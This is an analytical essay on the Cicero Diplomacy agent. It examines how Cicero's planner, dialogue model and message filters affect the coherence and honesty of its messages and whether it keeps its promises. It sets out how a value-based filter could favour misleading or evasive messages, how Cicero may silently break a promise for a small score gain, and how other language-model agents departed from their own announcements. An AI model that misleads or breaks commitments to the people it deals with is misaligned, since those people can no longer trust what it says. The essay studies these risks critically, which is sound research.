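The Cicero paper includes a complete sample of the dialogue model's input, with a conversation written by the model. It is autumn 1902, and Turkey is writing to Austria. Italy has fleets in the Ionian Sea and the Eastern Mediterranean. Turkey has a fleet in the Aegean, next to both, and Austria has one in Greece. Turkey has told Austria that it will move from the Aegean to the Ionian and support the move of Austria's army from Serbia to Rumania.

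The sample is a training example, in which the intent is a label. In a game, the planner would supply the intent in the same format. If Cicero were playing Turkey, the planner would first choose Turkey's four orders, which in the sample include the move to the Ionian and the support into Rumania. Cicero would then choose an action for Austria. The invented figures below show how it would make that choice.

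| Austria's action | Planner's forecast | Imitation intent model | Turkey's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet in Greece holds | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| The fleet supports Turkey into the Ionian | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| The fleet supports Turkey, and Austria's armies all leave the Turkish border | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

To be included in the intent, an action must have a probability of at least 0.05 in the planner's forecast and 0.04 in the imitation intent model. Turkey would gain most if Austria also left its border undefended, but the planner gives this too low a probability because it would be a poor move for Austria. Cicero therefore includes the fleet's support in the intent, even though Austria is more likely to hold.

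The dialogue model now has Turkey's and Austria's orders, and it writes a message that fits them. In the sample, Turkey asks Austria for support into the Ionian and explains that it cannot allow Italy in the Aegean. The request matches one of the intent's nine orders for that turn, the support from the fleet in Greece.

The explanation does not correspond to any of them. The dialogue model's input includes the board, which shows Italy's fleets close to the Aegean, and the model was trained on many human messages that give reasons of this kind. But the planner does not pass on the reason for its choice. If the move to the Ionian scored well mainly because it would open the way to Naples, the dialogue model could still write that Turkey was worried about the Aegean. Austria would then receive a sincere request with an explanation that might have nothing to do with why the move was chosen.

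The message also leaves out part of the sample. In the sample's orders for spring 1903, Turkey's fleet is still in the Aegean and tries again to enter the Ionian, so the intent implies that the autumn attempt will fail. Austria might want to know this before committing its fleet.

### What an intent cannot express

Much of what people say in Diplomacy is not about their own or the recipient's moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators mark the intended moves in 8,878 utterances from human games, ranging from a single word to several sentences. About half of the utterances (4,412) contained none, and only 598 gave complete information. Most of the rest left out details such as a unit's type or location, which players can often work out from the board.

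Cicero supplies an intent for every message, including those that do not discuss moves. In those messages, the planned orders may influence the general direction of the conversation, but they do not determine what the message claims. If Cicero tells Austria that it trusts Austria or is grateful for its help, no planned order would make the statement true or false, so comparing it with the orders cannot show whether it is sincere, as it can for a promised support order.

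A related problem is that Cicero's planner cannot decide that it needs information and tell the dialogue model to ask for it. In one example from the Cicero paper, the program plays England and asks Russia how it thinks Germany will open. A person might ask because the answer would affect their plans, but the dialogue model asks because people in similar positions do. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents give them little control over questions and explanations, or over when to reveal information for strategic reasons.

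Statements about third parties are a bigger gap, because exchanging such information is an important part of the game. An intent includes planned moves for only the sender and the recipient. When Cicero warns Germany that France may block one of its gains, the dialogue model has to infer the threat from the board and the conversation. The planner may predict France's moves well, but the dialogue model has no access to that prediction.

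An intent also cannot include alternative moves. In another example, England plans to support France into Belgium. It offers France this support and says it will probably move against Holland if France declines. The offer matches the plan, but the planner has not chosen what England would do in that case. The statement about Holland may therefore turn out to be wrong, even though the intent contains England's real orders.

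Hostile plans cause a different problem. An intent can express an attack, since an attack is a set of orders, but people seldom tell their victims about one. The labelling method makes such examples even rarer, because when a player planning an attack promises peace, the label should show peaceful moves. The dialogue model's training data therefore contains few messages to a victim that have the attack as their intent, and most of those are presumably open threats or messages about something else. Bakhtin and colleagues note that hostile intents sometimes fell outside what the model had learned to handle. Giving the dialogue model the real plan also risks revealing it to the player under attack.

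The paper's examples include three possible plans for England from the same position, with the messages Cicero generates for each. In one plan, England sends an army to Norway and moves into the Barents Sea against Russia. Cicero tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only whether it would object to an English army in Norway. In another plan, England also goes to Norway but helps France take Belgium instead of moving into the Barents Sea, and Cicero's message to Russia is identical.

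## Coherence: agreement with the plan, the board and earlier messages

An agent can have a plan and still send incoherent messages about it. Suppose Cicero plays Austria and plans to order its unit in Serbia to support Italy's move into Bulgaria. The dialogue model could still produce a message that names the wrong unit, or one that refuses to give the support Austria offered a minute earlier.

A message from Austria promising Italy support from Serbia can be coherent in four ways. It agrees with the plan if Austria intends to order the support, with the board if Austria has a unit in Serbia and the move is legal, and with the earlier conversation if Austria has not just told Italy the opposite. It agrees with Austria's messages to other players if Austria has not also told Turkey that the Serbian unit will stay out of the fight.

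Cicero's dialogue model receives the relevant information for all four, but the filters that check its output cover them unevenly.

| What a message should agree with | What the dialogue model receives | What checks the message |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | The intent | The intent-correspondence filter |
| The board | Units, supply centres and recent orders | The nonsense classifiers |
| Earlier messages to the same player | The conversation with that player | Some of the nonsense classifiers, and a rule against exact repeats |
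| Messages to other players | Cicero's conversations with those players | Nothing designed for the purpose |

Cicero's design therefore enforces agreement with the plan and the board, though imperfectly, and leaves the rest mostly to the dialogue model.

### Ratings of unfiltered messages

Bakhtin and colleagues measured how much the inputs improve messages before any filtering. They compared a language model that received only the conversation, a model that also received the board and recent orders, and Cicero's dialogue model, which receives all of these plus the intent. Each model wrote messages for 126 situations from human games, and two expert Diplomacy players rated them. A message counted as high quality if it was notably good compared with what an average person would write.

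| Input to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Board and recent orders added | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Intents added | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Adding the board to the model's input reduced the number of messages that conflicted with the board from 48 to 20, and adding intents reduced it only slightly further, to 16. Intents improved agreement with the plan more, reducing failures from 21 to 9, but about one message in 14 still did not fit the orders in the model's input.

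The 92.9% is less impressive compared with the 76.2% for the model that received neither the board nor the intent. That model could infer something about the plan from the conversation, but it probably also benefited from messages that mention no moves, which are common in human games and cannot contradict any plan.

How well a model predicted human messages was a poor guide to its coherence. Prediction is usually measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Adding the board to the model's input lowered perplexity only from 8.02 to 7.94, but it raised the share of messages that fitted the board by 22 percentage points. A wrong place name may be only one word, but it can make the whole message useless to an ally.

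Both raters were members of the Cicero team. They knew that models had written all the messages but not which model had written each one, so the comparison between models is reasonably fair. The percentages are a weaker guide to ordinary play, because the raters had picked the 126 situations for being interesting.

Newer general-purpose models do very well on a looser test. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to annotate 1,864 Diplomacy messages by several language models, and Claude judged that more than 98% of each model's messages matched the stated objectives. An objective is easier to match than a list of orders, so this does not show that these models are more coherent than Cicero. Coherence also did not make them good negotiators. For example, OpenAI's o1 ended with far fewer supply centres when negotiation was allowed than when it was not.

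### Sixteen classifiers for nonsense

Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game. If 12.7% of them had conflicted with the board, as in the rated sample, that would have been about 16 per game. The researchers therefore trained 16 classifiers that each estimate the probability that a message is nonsense.

The researchers automatically produced the bad messages needed for the classifiers from human ones. The simplest method swapped one name for another, so that "Move to Paris this turn" became "Move to Picardy this turn". Another method hid half of a message and had a language model fill the gaps without access to the board or the conversation, which usually gave fluent text that was often wrong in its details. The researchers also had a weak model write whole messages from a short stretch of conversation.

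Other examples targeted particular weaknesses. To imitate bad explanations, the researchers kept a human message up to a word such as "because" and had the weak model finish the sentence. They trained the gap-filling model further on messages containing numbers or words such as "can't" so that it would produce convincing errors of counting and negation. To imitate replies that do not follow from the conversation, they kept the message unchanged and deleted one to three of the messages before it.

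Each classifier learned to distinguish the human messages from one or more kinds of bad example. Twelve of the 16 also received the intent, so they could learn to detect some messages that did not fit the plan.

Cicero discards a message if any classifier's estimate exceeds its threshold. To choose the thresholds, the researchers tried random combinations and compared how much nonsense each caught with how many messages it blocked in total. They tested the combinations on messages that experts had labelled as sensible or not, taken from 11 games Cicero had played against people during development.

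The Cicero paper gives two figures for the share of nonsense messages that its classifiers catch. The supplement reports 90.2% on the 1,448 messages used to set the thresholds, while the main text reports 83% on a separate set of 362, of which 96 were nonsense. The 83% is the better estimate for new messages, since thresholds tend to perform best on the data used to choose them.

To reach this recall, the classifiers also blocked more than half of the sensible messages. At the chosen thresholds, they blocked 63.2% of the 1,448 messages, or about 915, of which only about 314 were nonsense and roughly 600 were sensible. Nonsense made up 24% of all the messages and about 6% of those that passed. In the league games, the classifiers blocked 52.8% of the messages they checked. No single classifier blocked more than 20%.

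A strict filter can also favour bland messages, because a short reply such as "ok" is unlikely to contain a mistake. The researchers checked for this on labelled messages from ten further games. Filtering reduced the median length by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. The classifiers therefore did not achieve their results mainly by removing long messages.

Related systems also had difficulty catching nonsense without blocking good messages. In *AutoReply* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), a study by a group that overlapped with the Cicero team, experienced players labelled 12% of messages from simpler Diplomacy agents playing against one another as nonsense. In one message, Russia told Italy that it should have taken Marseilles, which Italy already held. In another, Austria blamed the website for sending duplicate messages, although Austria had sent no duplicates.

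A classifier trained on these labels caught 73% of the nonsense in a test set, but only 25% of the messages it flagged were nonsense. Shi and colleagues also tried using the dialogue model as the detector. If the model assigned a high probability to a reply such as "I don't understand your messages", they treated the message before it as suspect. A search program found 2,805 useful replies. Together, these replies caught 51% of the nonsense, and 29% of the messages they flagged were nonsense, so they performed about as well overall as the classifier.

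Current models can still misdescribe the state of play, even in much simpler games. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a game in which each player chooses A (defect) or B (cooperate). In one exchange, Claude called it cooperation when both players chose A. The paper presents this exchange as one of several selected examples, so it does not show how common the error is.

### Checking a message against the plan

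The intent-correspondence filter is meant to catch messages that fit the board but contradict the plan. It takes the sender's planned orders for the current turn from the intent and uses an imitation model to estimate their probability, given the board and the conversation so far. It then adds the candidate message to the conversation and estimates the probability again. If the probability falls by more than a set amount, Cicero discards the message.

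In the invented example below, Cicero plays England and plans to send an army to Norway. Before the message, the imitation model gives England's planned orders a probability of 0.300.

| Candidate message to Russia | Probability afterwards | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sending an army to Norway." | 0.550 | +0.250 | Passes |
| "I'll leave Norway alone this turn." | 0.040 | −0.260 | Discarded |
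| "Let's keep talking, I think we can help each other." | 0.299 | −0.001 | Passes |
| "Turkey told me he is about to attack you." | 0.302 | +0.002 | Passes, whether or not Turkey said it |

The researchers set the threshold at −0.005, using 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. Experts had found that 20 of the messages contradicted their intents. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also discarded about 240 of the other messages (24%), so roughly one in 20 discarded messages was a known mismatch. Filtering reduced the share of mismatches from 2% to about 0.9%.

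The estimate of 65% is very uncertain because it is based on only 20 mismatches. A standard calculation gives a range of about 43% to 82%, without accounting for the fact that the researchers set the threshold on the same messages. They also had a Diplomacy expert review the filter's decisions in five games that Cicero played against itself. Most of the blocked messages did not clearly contradict the plan, but the expert thought the dialogue was better without them and described some as "generic waffle". In the league games, the filter blocked 18.8% of generated messages.

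The filter may work worst when a plan is unexpected. The supplement appears to describe the change as the difference between two probabilities. If so, a planned action that starts with a probability below 0.005 cannot trigger the filter, because its probability cannot fall by that much. Suppose Austria plans to attack Italy after a long friendly conversation, and the imitation model gives the attack a probability of 0.004. The message "I won't attack you" could reduce this almost to zero and still pass. The dialogue model is also less reliable with hostile intents like this one.

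An agent's messages reliably match its plan only if something ties the two together. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three recent language models played repeated games in which each agent recorded a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When agents departed from their announcements, they had usually planned to do so, and in the conditions with the most deception more than 90% of departures were planned. The same model could be completely honest in one game and depart from nearly all its announcements in another. These agents had a plan available when they wrote their announcements, but nothing required the two to match, whereas Cicero's training and filter push its messages to match its plan.

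### What the filters let through

The filters examine only messages that the dialogue model has written, so they don't check Cicero's silence. A separate model, the message scheduler, decides whether Cicero should write to a player, based on the conversation and the board but not the intent. The researchers therefore added rules to make Cicero talk more. During the first two years of the game, it tries to write to every player each turn. Later, it tries to write to a player if its first plan of the turn has one of them supporting or convoying the other, or both attacking a common opponent. No such rule applies when Cicero plans to attack the player, although the scheduler may still trigger a message.

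Vague messages also pass the intent-correspondence filter easily, because a friendly remark about working together hardly changes the probability of any particular orders. A separate rule blocks messages under 20 characters if they would be Cicero's first to that player in the turn or follow another short one. This rule removed 10% of a sample of 1,330 generated messages, but it doesn't block long, friendly messages that reveal nothing about Cicero's plan.

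False claims about other matters are harder to catch. If Cicero reports a conversation with Turkey that never took place, the message may leave its own orders just as likely as before. The dialogue model receives Cicero's real conversation with Turkey, so it has the information it needs to be accurate, but the intent-correspondence filter does not check the message's accuracy. A nonsense classifier might catch the error if the message resembled one of the bad examples from its training.

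Cicero relies on a list of roughly 100 blocked words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to limit claims about things outside the game. The researchers compiled it because the dialogue model invented details about its personal life, earlier games and problems with the website. The list removed 0.8% of the sample. It prevents some false statements by keeping Cicero off these subjects, but it does not check whether a statement is true.

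### Messages to different players

If Cicero plays Austria, its messages to Italy and Turkey should describe the same Austrian moves, because both are based on one set of planned orders. But in the league games, the machines generating messages to the two players might have used slightly different versions of the plan.

Cicero chooses the rest of each intent, the recipient's orders, separately for each conversation, and the procedure doesn't require its proposals to different players to be compatible. As England, for example, Cicero might encourage both France and Germany to move into Belgium, where their units would block each other.

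Statements about later turns are less constrained still. The planner does not choose orders for those turns, so two intents written at the same moment can differ even on Cicero's own moves for next spring. Cicero could tell France that it will go north next year and tell Germany that it will go south, and each message would match its own intent.

France and Germany may not notice such a conflict unless they compare notes. A contradiction within one conversation is much easier to notice.

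### The move to Venice

The Cicero paper describes a test game in which Cicero played Austria and a member of the research team played Italy. Austria asked whether Italy could move its army from Venice to Piedmont and bring another from Apulia into Venice. Italy replied that it was planning exactly that. Later, Austria wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy would hold there instead.

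Venice borders the Austrian home territory of Trieste, so Austria had a plausible reason to worry about an Italian army there. But the army from Apulia could enter Venice only if the army already there left. When Austria asked Italy to hold, it was asking Italy to abandon both moves that Austria itself had proposed.

Italy pointed out the contradiction ("You suggested I move to Venice!") but agreed to hold and offered to support Austria into the Aegean. Austria accepted the support and said all was well. It did not acknowledge its earlier suggestion or explain why it had changed its mind.

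The published example shows the messages but not the intents behind them, so the cause is uncertain. Cicero may have recalculated its plan and chosen a different action for Italy, in which case each of Austria's messages could have matched the intent at the time it was sent. Or the intent may have stayed the same and the dialogue model may have departed from it. In either case, the intent-correspondence filter could easily have missed the contradiction, because it tests only the sender's own orders and the contradiction was about Italy's.

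The nonsense classifiers had a better chance of catching the reversal, since most of them received the earlier messages. But they were trained largely on messages with wrong details, and Austria's objection named a real place and a possible move. People also change their minds in human games, so a reversal was weak evidence of nonsense. The classifier trained on conversations with missing messages came closest to testing whether a message followed from the earlier ones, and it blocked only 1.2% of messages in the league games.

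In its announcement of Cicero, Meta AI said that the filters ensure messages are consistent with the board and with earlier messages. Later on the same page, it presented the Venice exchange and acknowledged that the filters were not perfect.

Austria contradicted itself without making a false statement about its own moves. It asked a question and later expressed a preference. If the plan had changed between the two messages, the reversal could have happened even if each message had perfectly matched the plan behind it. Coherence with a plan therefore does not guarantee consistency over time. It does not guarantee truthfulness either, because a message can fit every planned order and still be false about something the plan does not cover.

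## Withholding: choosing messages by their effect on the hearer

Cicero writes its messages from its real plan, and sometimes that plan is to attack the player it is writing to. A message may then reveal the target territory in time for the recipient to defend it, a problem Bakhtin and colleagues call "information leakage". They accepted this risk because using the real plan made Cicero as honest and as good at coordinating as they could make it, and they added a filter to reduce the leaks.

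The problem has been compared to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who intends to play rock should not say so, because anyone who believes the announcement will play paper and win. A player who says nothing is as likely to win as to lose. A player who falsely announces paper does better still against a trusting opponent, who will play scissors and lose. Ranking messages by their results therefore puts silence above the truth, and a believable lie above silence. Cicero's filter ranks messages by their expected results, so it might favour false reassurance as well as discretion.

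### How the value-based filter works

The dialogue model writes eight candidate messages from the same intent. The filter adds each message separately to the conversation and uses the imitation model to predict how people in the recipient's position would usually play after reading it. This prediction becomes the recipient's new anchor policy. The filter then runs DiL-piKL for Cicero and the recipient, as the planner does, and calculates the expected score of Cicero's planned orders against the recipient's predicted play. The planned orders stay the same, so the scores differ only because of the recipient's predicted response.

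In the invented example below, Cicero plays Austria and plans to support Italy into Bulgaria, as promised, but also to attack Venice. Austria's expected score is 0.200 if Italy leaves Venice undefended and 0.160 if Italy defends it. Before any message, Italy has a 40% chance of defending, so Austria's expected score is 0.184.

| Candidate message to Italy | Chance that Italy defends Venice | Austria's expected score | Result |
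|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm moving into Venice this turn." | 90% | 0.164 | Discarded |
| "Is anything covering Venice?" | 70% | 0.172 | Discarded |
| "Any news from France?" | 45% | 0.182 | Discarded |
| "What are your plans for next year?" | 40% | 0.184 | Kept |
| "Good luck this turn!" | 35% | 0.186 | Kept |
| "Serbia is supporting you into Bulgaria." | 25% | 0.190 | Kept |
| "Turkey has a fleet next to Naples." | 20% | 0.192 | Kept |
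| "I'm staying out of Venice." | 10% | 0.196 | Kept |

The filter discards the three lowest-scoring messages, and Cicero picks at random from the other five. Two of the discarded messages would have warned Italy. The third, a question about France, was harmless but scored slightly lower than the five that were kept. The highest-scoring message is a lie, which the value-based filter keeps and the intent-correspondence filter is meant to catch.

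The filter applies only when the choice of message seems to matter, meaning that the highest score is either at least 0.007 above the lowest or at least 1.1 times the lowest. A difference of 0.007 is roughly a twentieth of an even share of the score. The ratio matters only when the lowest score is below 0.07, because a 10% increase is then less than 0.007. Bakhtin and colleagues chose these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time and would not act on meaningless differences.

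Cicero filters its candidate messages to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. Meta AI says that the filtering is done to "maximize value", which suggests that Cicero sends the message with the highest score, but the researchers deliberately avoided this.

In a test of the filter, Diplomacy experts compared pairs of messages, one kept and one discarded, from 127 situations. When the experts preferred one of the two, they chose the kept message 62% of the time. This is better than chance, but it excludes the pairs for which they had no preference. It is also weak evidence of honesty, since an expert might prefer a message because it coordinates a move well, conceals an attack or is a good lie.

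### Withholding, misleading and lying

Noam Brown said that Cicero might withhold details from a player it had chosen to attack, which is what the filter is meant to do. Whether the filter does more than that depends on how withholding differs from misleading and lying.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie in the traditional sense is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. A human player who said "I'm staying out of Venice" while planning to attack it would be lying, but one who said nothing about Venice would not, because they would have made no statement. Some writers count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying, but this erases a distinction that matters for Cicero. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*,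 distinguishes withholding information from both lying and deception.

A misleading message leaves the hearer with a false belief, whether or not the message is false. The remark about Turkey's fleet might be true and still mislead Italy, if it made Italy think the main danger this turn was in the south. Philosophers use the word "palter" for a true statement made to mislead. The encyclopedia's examples include Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship", which he meant people to take as a denial that there had ever been one.

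"Good luck this turn!" isn't a statement, so it cannot be a lie under the traditional definition. But it can still deceive, since Italy might reasonably take it as a sign of peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that greetings and questions can also deceive.

Silence is harder to classify. If Italy has no idea what Austria will do, silence leaves it ignorant but not mistaken, and philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant is deception. If Italy wrongly believes that Austria will keep the peace, silence lets that belief continue, which the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan call deception by omission.

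Mahon's *Secrets vs. Lies* distinguishes reticence, secrecy, deception and lying. A reticent speaker leaves out irrelevant things that nobody expects to hear, such as a salary when talking to a stranger on a plane. Keeping a secret goes further than reticence but also involves no deception. An attack on Venice is plainly relevant when Austria and Italy are discussing this turn's moves, so leaving it out is at least secrecy. Diplomacy players know that others hide their attacks, so silence is less likely to mislead them than it would be between friends.

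The value-based filter cannot choose silence because it compares only messages, and the message scheduler has no information about the planned attack. Cicero therefore withholds information about an attack mostly by sending messages about something else. Mahon quotes Immanuel Kant's observation that people who talk freely but prudently keep secrets best, because they always know how to "interpose with something else".

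### The argument that the filter favours misleading messages

The value-based filter scores a message by the response it is likely to produce, and a player who believes something false can respond in a way that benefits Cicero. If misleading messages therefore tend to score higher than others, discarding the lowest-scoring messages leaves a larger share of misleading ones. The filter would then make Cicero less honest, even though nobody designed it to deceive.

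The first step follows from the filter's design. The second also holds in at least some cases, because Austria gains if Italy wrongly believes that Venice is safe. Like the rest of Cicero's planning, the score does not account for the distrust that may follow.

The last step is less certain because a message can score well without giving the hearer a false belief. If Austria needs Italy's support, an accurate message about where to send it will usually score higher than a confusing one. The filter may therefore favour misleading messages when Cicero is hiding an attack and accurate ones when it is arranging a joint move, since messages can differ widely in value in both situations.

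Even during an attack, what the filter removes depends on the mix of eight candidate messages. If three reveal the attack and five are harmless, the filter removes only the three that reveal it. If one reveals the attack, five are harmless and two are misleading, the filter removes the revealing message and two harmless ones, assuming the misleading ones score highest. The chance of sending a misleading message then rises from two in eight to two in five.

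The filter relies on an imitation model, which false thanks can mislead, as in the example of England's convoy to Belgium. The filter could therefore give a high score to a message that falsely thanked Italy for promising to leave Venice. Bakhtin and colleagues limit this risk by letting a message affect the score only through the anchor policy. Planning then reduces the predicted effect of offers that are too good to be true and of requests for obviously bad moves, but it would reduce the effect of a plausible falsehood less.

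Some definitions of deception do not require intention. Park and colleagues call a system deceptive if it regularly causes false beliefs while pursuing a goal other than the truth. A later survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), also describes AI deception as causing false beliefs that benefit the system. If the filter consistently favoured messages that caused false beliefs because they raised Cicero's score, it would fit both descriptions. The traditional philosophical definition also requires someone to intend the false beliefs, and it is not obvious who that would be.

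### Replies to the argument

The filter should have few outright lies to favour, because the dialogue model writes all eight candidates from Cicero's real plan, and the filter does not edit messages or prompt the dialogue model for false ones. But the candidates may include many evasive messages, since a message can fit the real plan without mentioning the attack, and the dialogue model learned from people who seldom announced their attacks to their victims. The model is also less reliable when the intent is hostile, which is when a false denial would be most useful.

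Cicero's other filters offer some protection too. The intent-correspondence filter discards messages that make Cicero's planned orders much less likely, so it should remove many denials of an attack. During an attack, it works against the value-based filter, which favours messages that make the recipient less likely to defend.

However, the intent-correspondence filter uses the probability of all Cicero's orders together, so a true statement about one order can hide another. Suppose the imitation model gives Austria, played by Cicero, a 50% chance of supporting Italy into Bulgaria. The chance that Austria attacks Venice is 10% if it gives the support and 30% if it does not, or 20% overall. Austria actually plans to do both, which has a probability of 5% under the model.

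Austria now sincerely promises Italy that Serbia will support the move, and the chance of support rises to 90%. If the other figures stay the same, the probability of Austria's real plan rises to 9%, so the message passes the filter. Yet the overall chance of an attack has fallen to 12%, so Italy has less reason to defend Venice. The remark about Turkey's fleet could also pass, because it may distract Italy without changing what anyone expects Austria to do.

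The selection effect is limited mainly because the filter discards only three of the eight candidate messages. Even if it keeps every misleading message, the chance of sending one rises by a factor of at most 1.6 (8/5). If Cicero instead always sent the highest-scoring message, a single misleading candidate could go from a 12.5% chance of being sent to certainty.

The filter also applies only about 15% of the time. If misleading messages were equally common in all situations, a 60% increase in those cases would raise their overall frequency by only 9%. But they are probably more common when Cicero plans an attack, and a low average does not reduce the harm to a player who receives one just before losing Venice.

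Choosing better messages may not have helped Cicero much. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran games in which Cicero could send either no messages or only basic strategic information. The Information Sciences Institute reports that these limits did not significantly affect Cicero's high score. This suggests that Cicero did not need misleading messages to win, but it does not show how often Cicero sent them.

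### What would settle the question

These replies make a large increase in outright lies unlikely. They do not show whether the filter makes misleading messages more common, which depends on whether the messages it keeps are misleading more often than those it discards.

Researchers could measure this by showing experts each candidate message from situations where the filter applied, along with the conversation, the board and Cicero's planned orders. Without knowing which messages the filter had kept, the experts would judge whether each one would leave the recipient with a false belief about something important. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the league games, so if the filter applied to 15% of them, there would be about 790 such situations, enough to detect a modest difference.

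The comparison should separate planned attacks on the recipient from attempts to cooperate, since the filter may have opposite effects in the two cases. It should also include the other filters, because a misleading candidate message does no harm if Cicero discards it before sending it.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that deception is often hard to measure in language models because strategic deception depends on what the model believes, and its apparent beliefs can change with the context or the role it is playing. This test would avoid much of that difficulty, because Cicero's orders are on record and the experts would be judging the recipient's likely beliefs, not Cicero's. If kept messages were misleading more often than discarded ones, the filter would be making Cicero less honest, even if every message Cicero sent matched its plan.

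## Commitment: what happens to a promise when the plan changes

Austria can sincerely promise to support Italy's move into Bulgaria with its Serbian unit, then change its plan. Italy's attack will probably fail unless the support order is still in place when the turn ends. Such a promise is a commitment because the speaker says it will make a particular move and the hearer can plan around it. A speaker that makes a different move has broken the commitment, whether it was lying, accepted a better offer or learned something that made the move pointless.

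A kept promise does not show that the speaker felt bound by it. Austria may order the support because it is still Austria's best move, and would have ordered it without promising anything. The promise makes a difference only when Austria would do better by breaking it, so only those cases show how reliable Cicero's promises are.

### Changes of plan that nobody announces

Cicero computes a new plan when it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest one when the turn ends. This makes it a better ally in some ways, because it can respond to what its partners tell it. But a new plan can leave out an order that Cicero has already promised.

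To save time in the league games, Cicero reused its plan for several outgoing messages if nobody had written to it in the meantime, so most changes of plan in those games probably followed messages from other players. A plan could also change without new information, because the planner draws many of its candidate actions and predicted responses at random. When two moves have similar expected scores, the planner may choose the first in one run and the second in the next. This is an inference from the design, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not report how often it happened.

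If Cicero is playing Austria and a message from Turkey leads it to drop the Serbian support order, nothing in the program requires it to tell Italy. The message scheduler does not receive the plan, and a message from Turkey does not cause it to check again whether to write to Italy. The rule that prompts messages about joint moves uses only the first plan of the turn, so a later change does not trigger it.

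If Italy writes again, Cicero bases its reply on the new plan. The intent-correspondence filter should block a repeat of the old promise, because that promise contradicts the new orders. However, a friendly reply that does not mention Serbia would pass. The filter compares each new message with the current plan, but no filter checks whether that plan breaks an earlier promise.

In the league, Cicero could make a promise after abandoning the plan behind it, because separate machines wrote its messages and updated its orders. For example, one machine might start writing a promise of support to Italy just before a message arrived from Turkey. The machine that updated orders could then drop the support before the promise reached Italy.

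### How much Cicero must gain to break a promise

A promise influences Cicero's own move mainly because its rule for choosing moves slightly favours what people would probably do after the same conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues say this makes Cicero prefer moves consistent with its dialogue when several have similar expected scores.

The rule also determines how similar the scores must be. Cicero breaks a promise if

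u(break) − u(keep) > 0.003 · ln(τ(keep)/τ(break))

Here u is an action's expected final score and τ is its anchor probability. If the dialogue makes keeping the deal nine times as likely as breaking it, the right-hand side is 0.003 · ln 9, or about 0.0066. An average player's share of the score is 0.143, so Cicero would break the deal for a gain of less than a twentieth of an average share.

Even a much firmer promise raises this threshold only slightly, because the rule uses the logarithm of the odds.

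| Odds of keeping the deal under the anchor policy | Gain above which Cicero breaks it | Gain as a share of an average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.0066 | about 5% |
| 99 to 1 | 0.0138 | about 10% |
| 999 to 1 | 0.0207 | about 15% |

The promise itself accounts for only part of the threshold. If people in Austria's position would give the support three times out of four without promising it, the odds of support are already 3 to 1. A promise that raises them to 9 to 1 triples the odds, which adds only 0.003 · ln 3, or about 0.0033, to the threshold.

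A single supply centre can be worth far more than this. Suppose the five surviving players are about to finish the last turn of a league game with 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, with Cicero on 6. Its share of the score would be 36/250, or 0.144. If it breaks a promise and takes a centre from a player with 5, its share rises to 49/254, or 0.193. To prevent this, the dialogue would have to make keeping the promise about 12 million times as likely as breaking it. Earlier in the game, a centre usually adds less to the expected score because its new owner may lose it again, but the gain can still exceed 0.0066.

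Two other features of the planner may make promises more binding. First, it multiplies its anchor strengths by ten on the opening turn. If this also applies to the weight of 0.003, as the Cicero paper's mention of Cicero's own openings suggests, the threshold at odds of 9 to 1 rises to 0.066 on that turn. Second, the planner considers only 35 actions. If people would almost never break a promise after a particular conversation, those 35 may include no action that breaks it, and Cicero then cannot break the promise.

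A promise can also increase what Cicero would gain by breaking it. In the invented example of the attack on Venice, Austria's expected score from attacking was 0.184 before any message. It rose to 0.196 after Austria said it would stay out of Venice, because Italy became less likely to defend. Suppose Austria had not yet decided to attack, and staying out was worth 0.188 whatever Italy did. Austria would plan to stay out and could sincerely say so. Once Italy believed it, attacking would be worth 0.008 more than staying out. At odds of 9 to 1, that is enough for Cicero to break the promise the next time it computes a plan. Bakhtin and colleagues do not report such a case, but Cicero's design allows it.

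### Costs that the planner does not count

A person in Austria's place might keep the promise anyway so that Italy would cooperate next year. Cicero's planner does not account for these long-term effects. If Austria withholds the support, the value function gives the resulting position the same estimate whether or not Austria had promised that support.

Cicero can respond to Italy's distrust only once it shows in the conversation. If Italy complains on the next turn, the imitation model can predict that Italy will be less cooperative, and the planner can adjust. By then, Cicero has lost some of Italy's trust.

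The missing penalty probably matters most in the early years, when a lost ally could have given several more turns of support. On the last turn, Italy cannot retaliate in the same game. It would also have struggled to do so in a later league game, because players could not see one another's usernames during play.

Cicero keeps no list of its promises, so its only record of them is the text of its conversations. The imitation model can take in at most 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), including the board and recent orders, and the program cuts off anything beyond that. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, so a promise made in 1902 about 1904 may no longer be in the input by 1904, and would then have no direct effect on the anchor policy.

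These conclusions come from Cicero's design. The published examples show that its plans respond to messages and that it once reversed its advice about Venice, but they do not show how often it broke its promises. The two dozen games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran between Cicero and people provide more direct evidence.

### Contracts between agents without language

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much Diplomacy agents can gain by breaking agreements. The agents used formal contracts instead of language. A contract specifies which actions each of two players may take on the coming turn, so it is clear whether a player has broken it. The agents had learned to play by imitating people and then through reinforcement learning, and the researchers kept the agents' policies and value functions fixed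 during the experiments.

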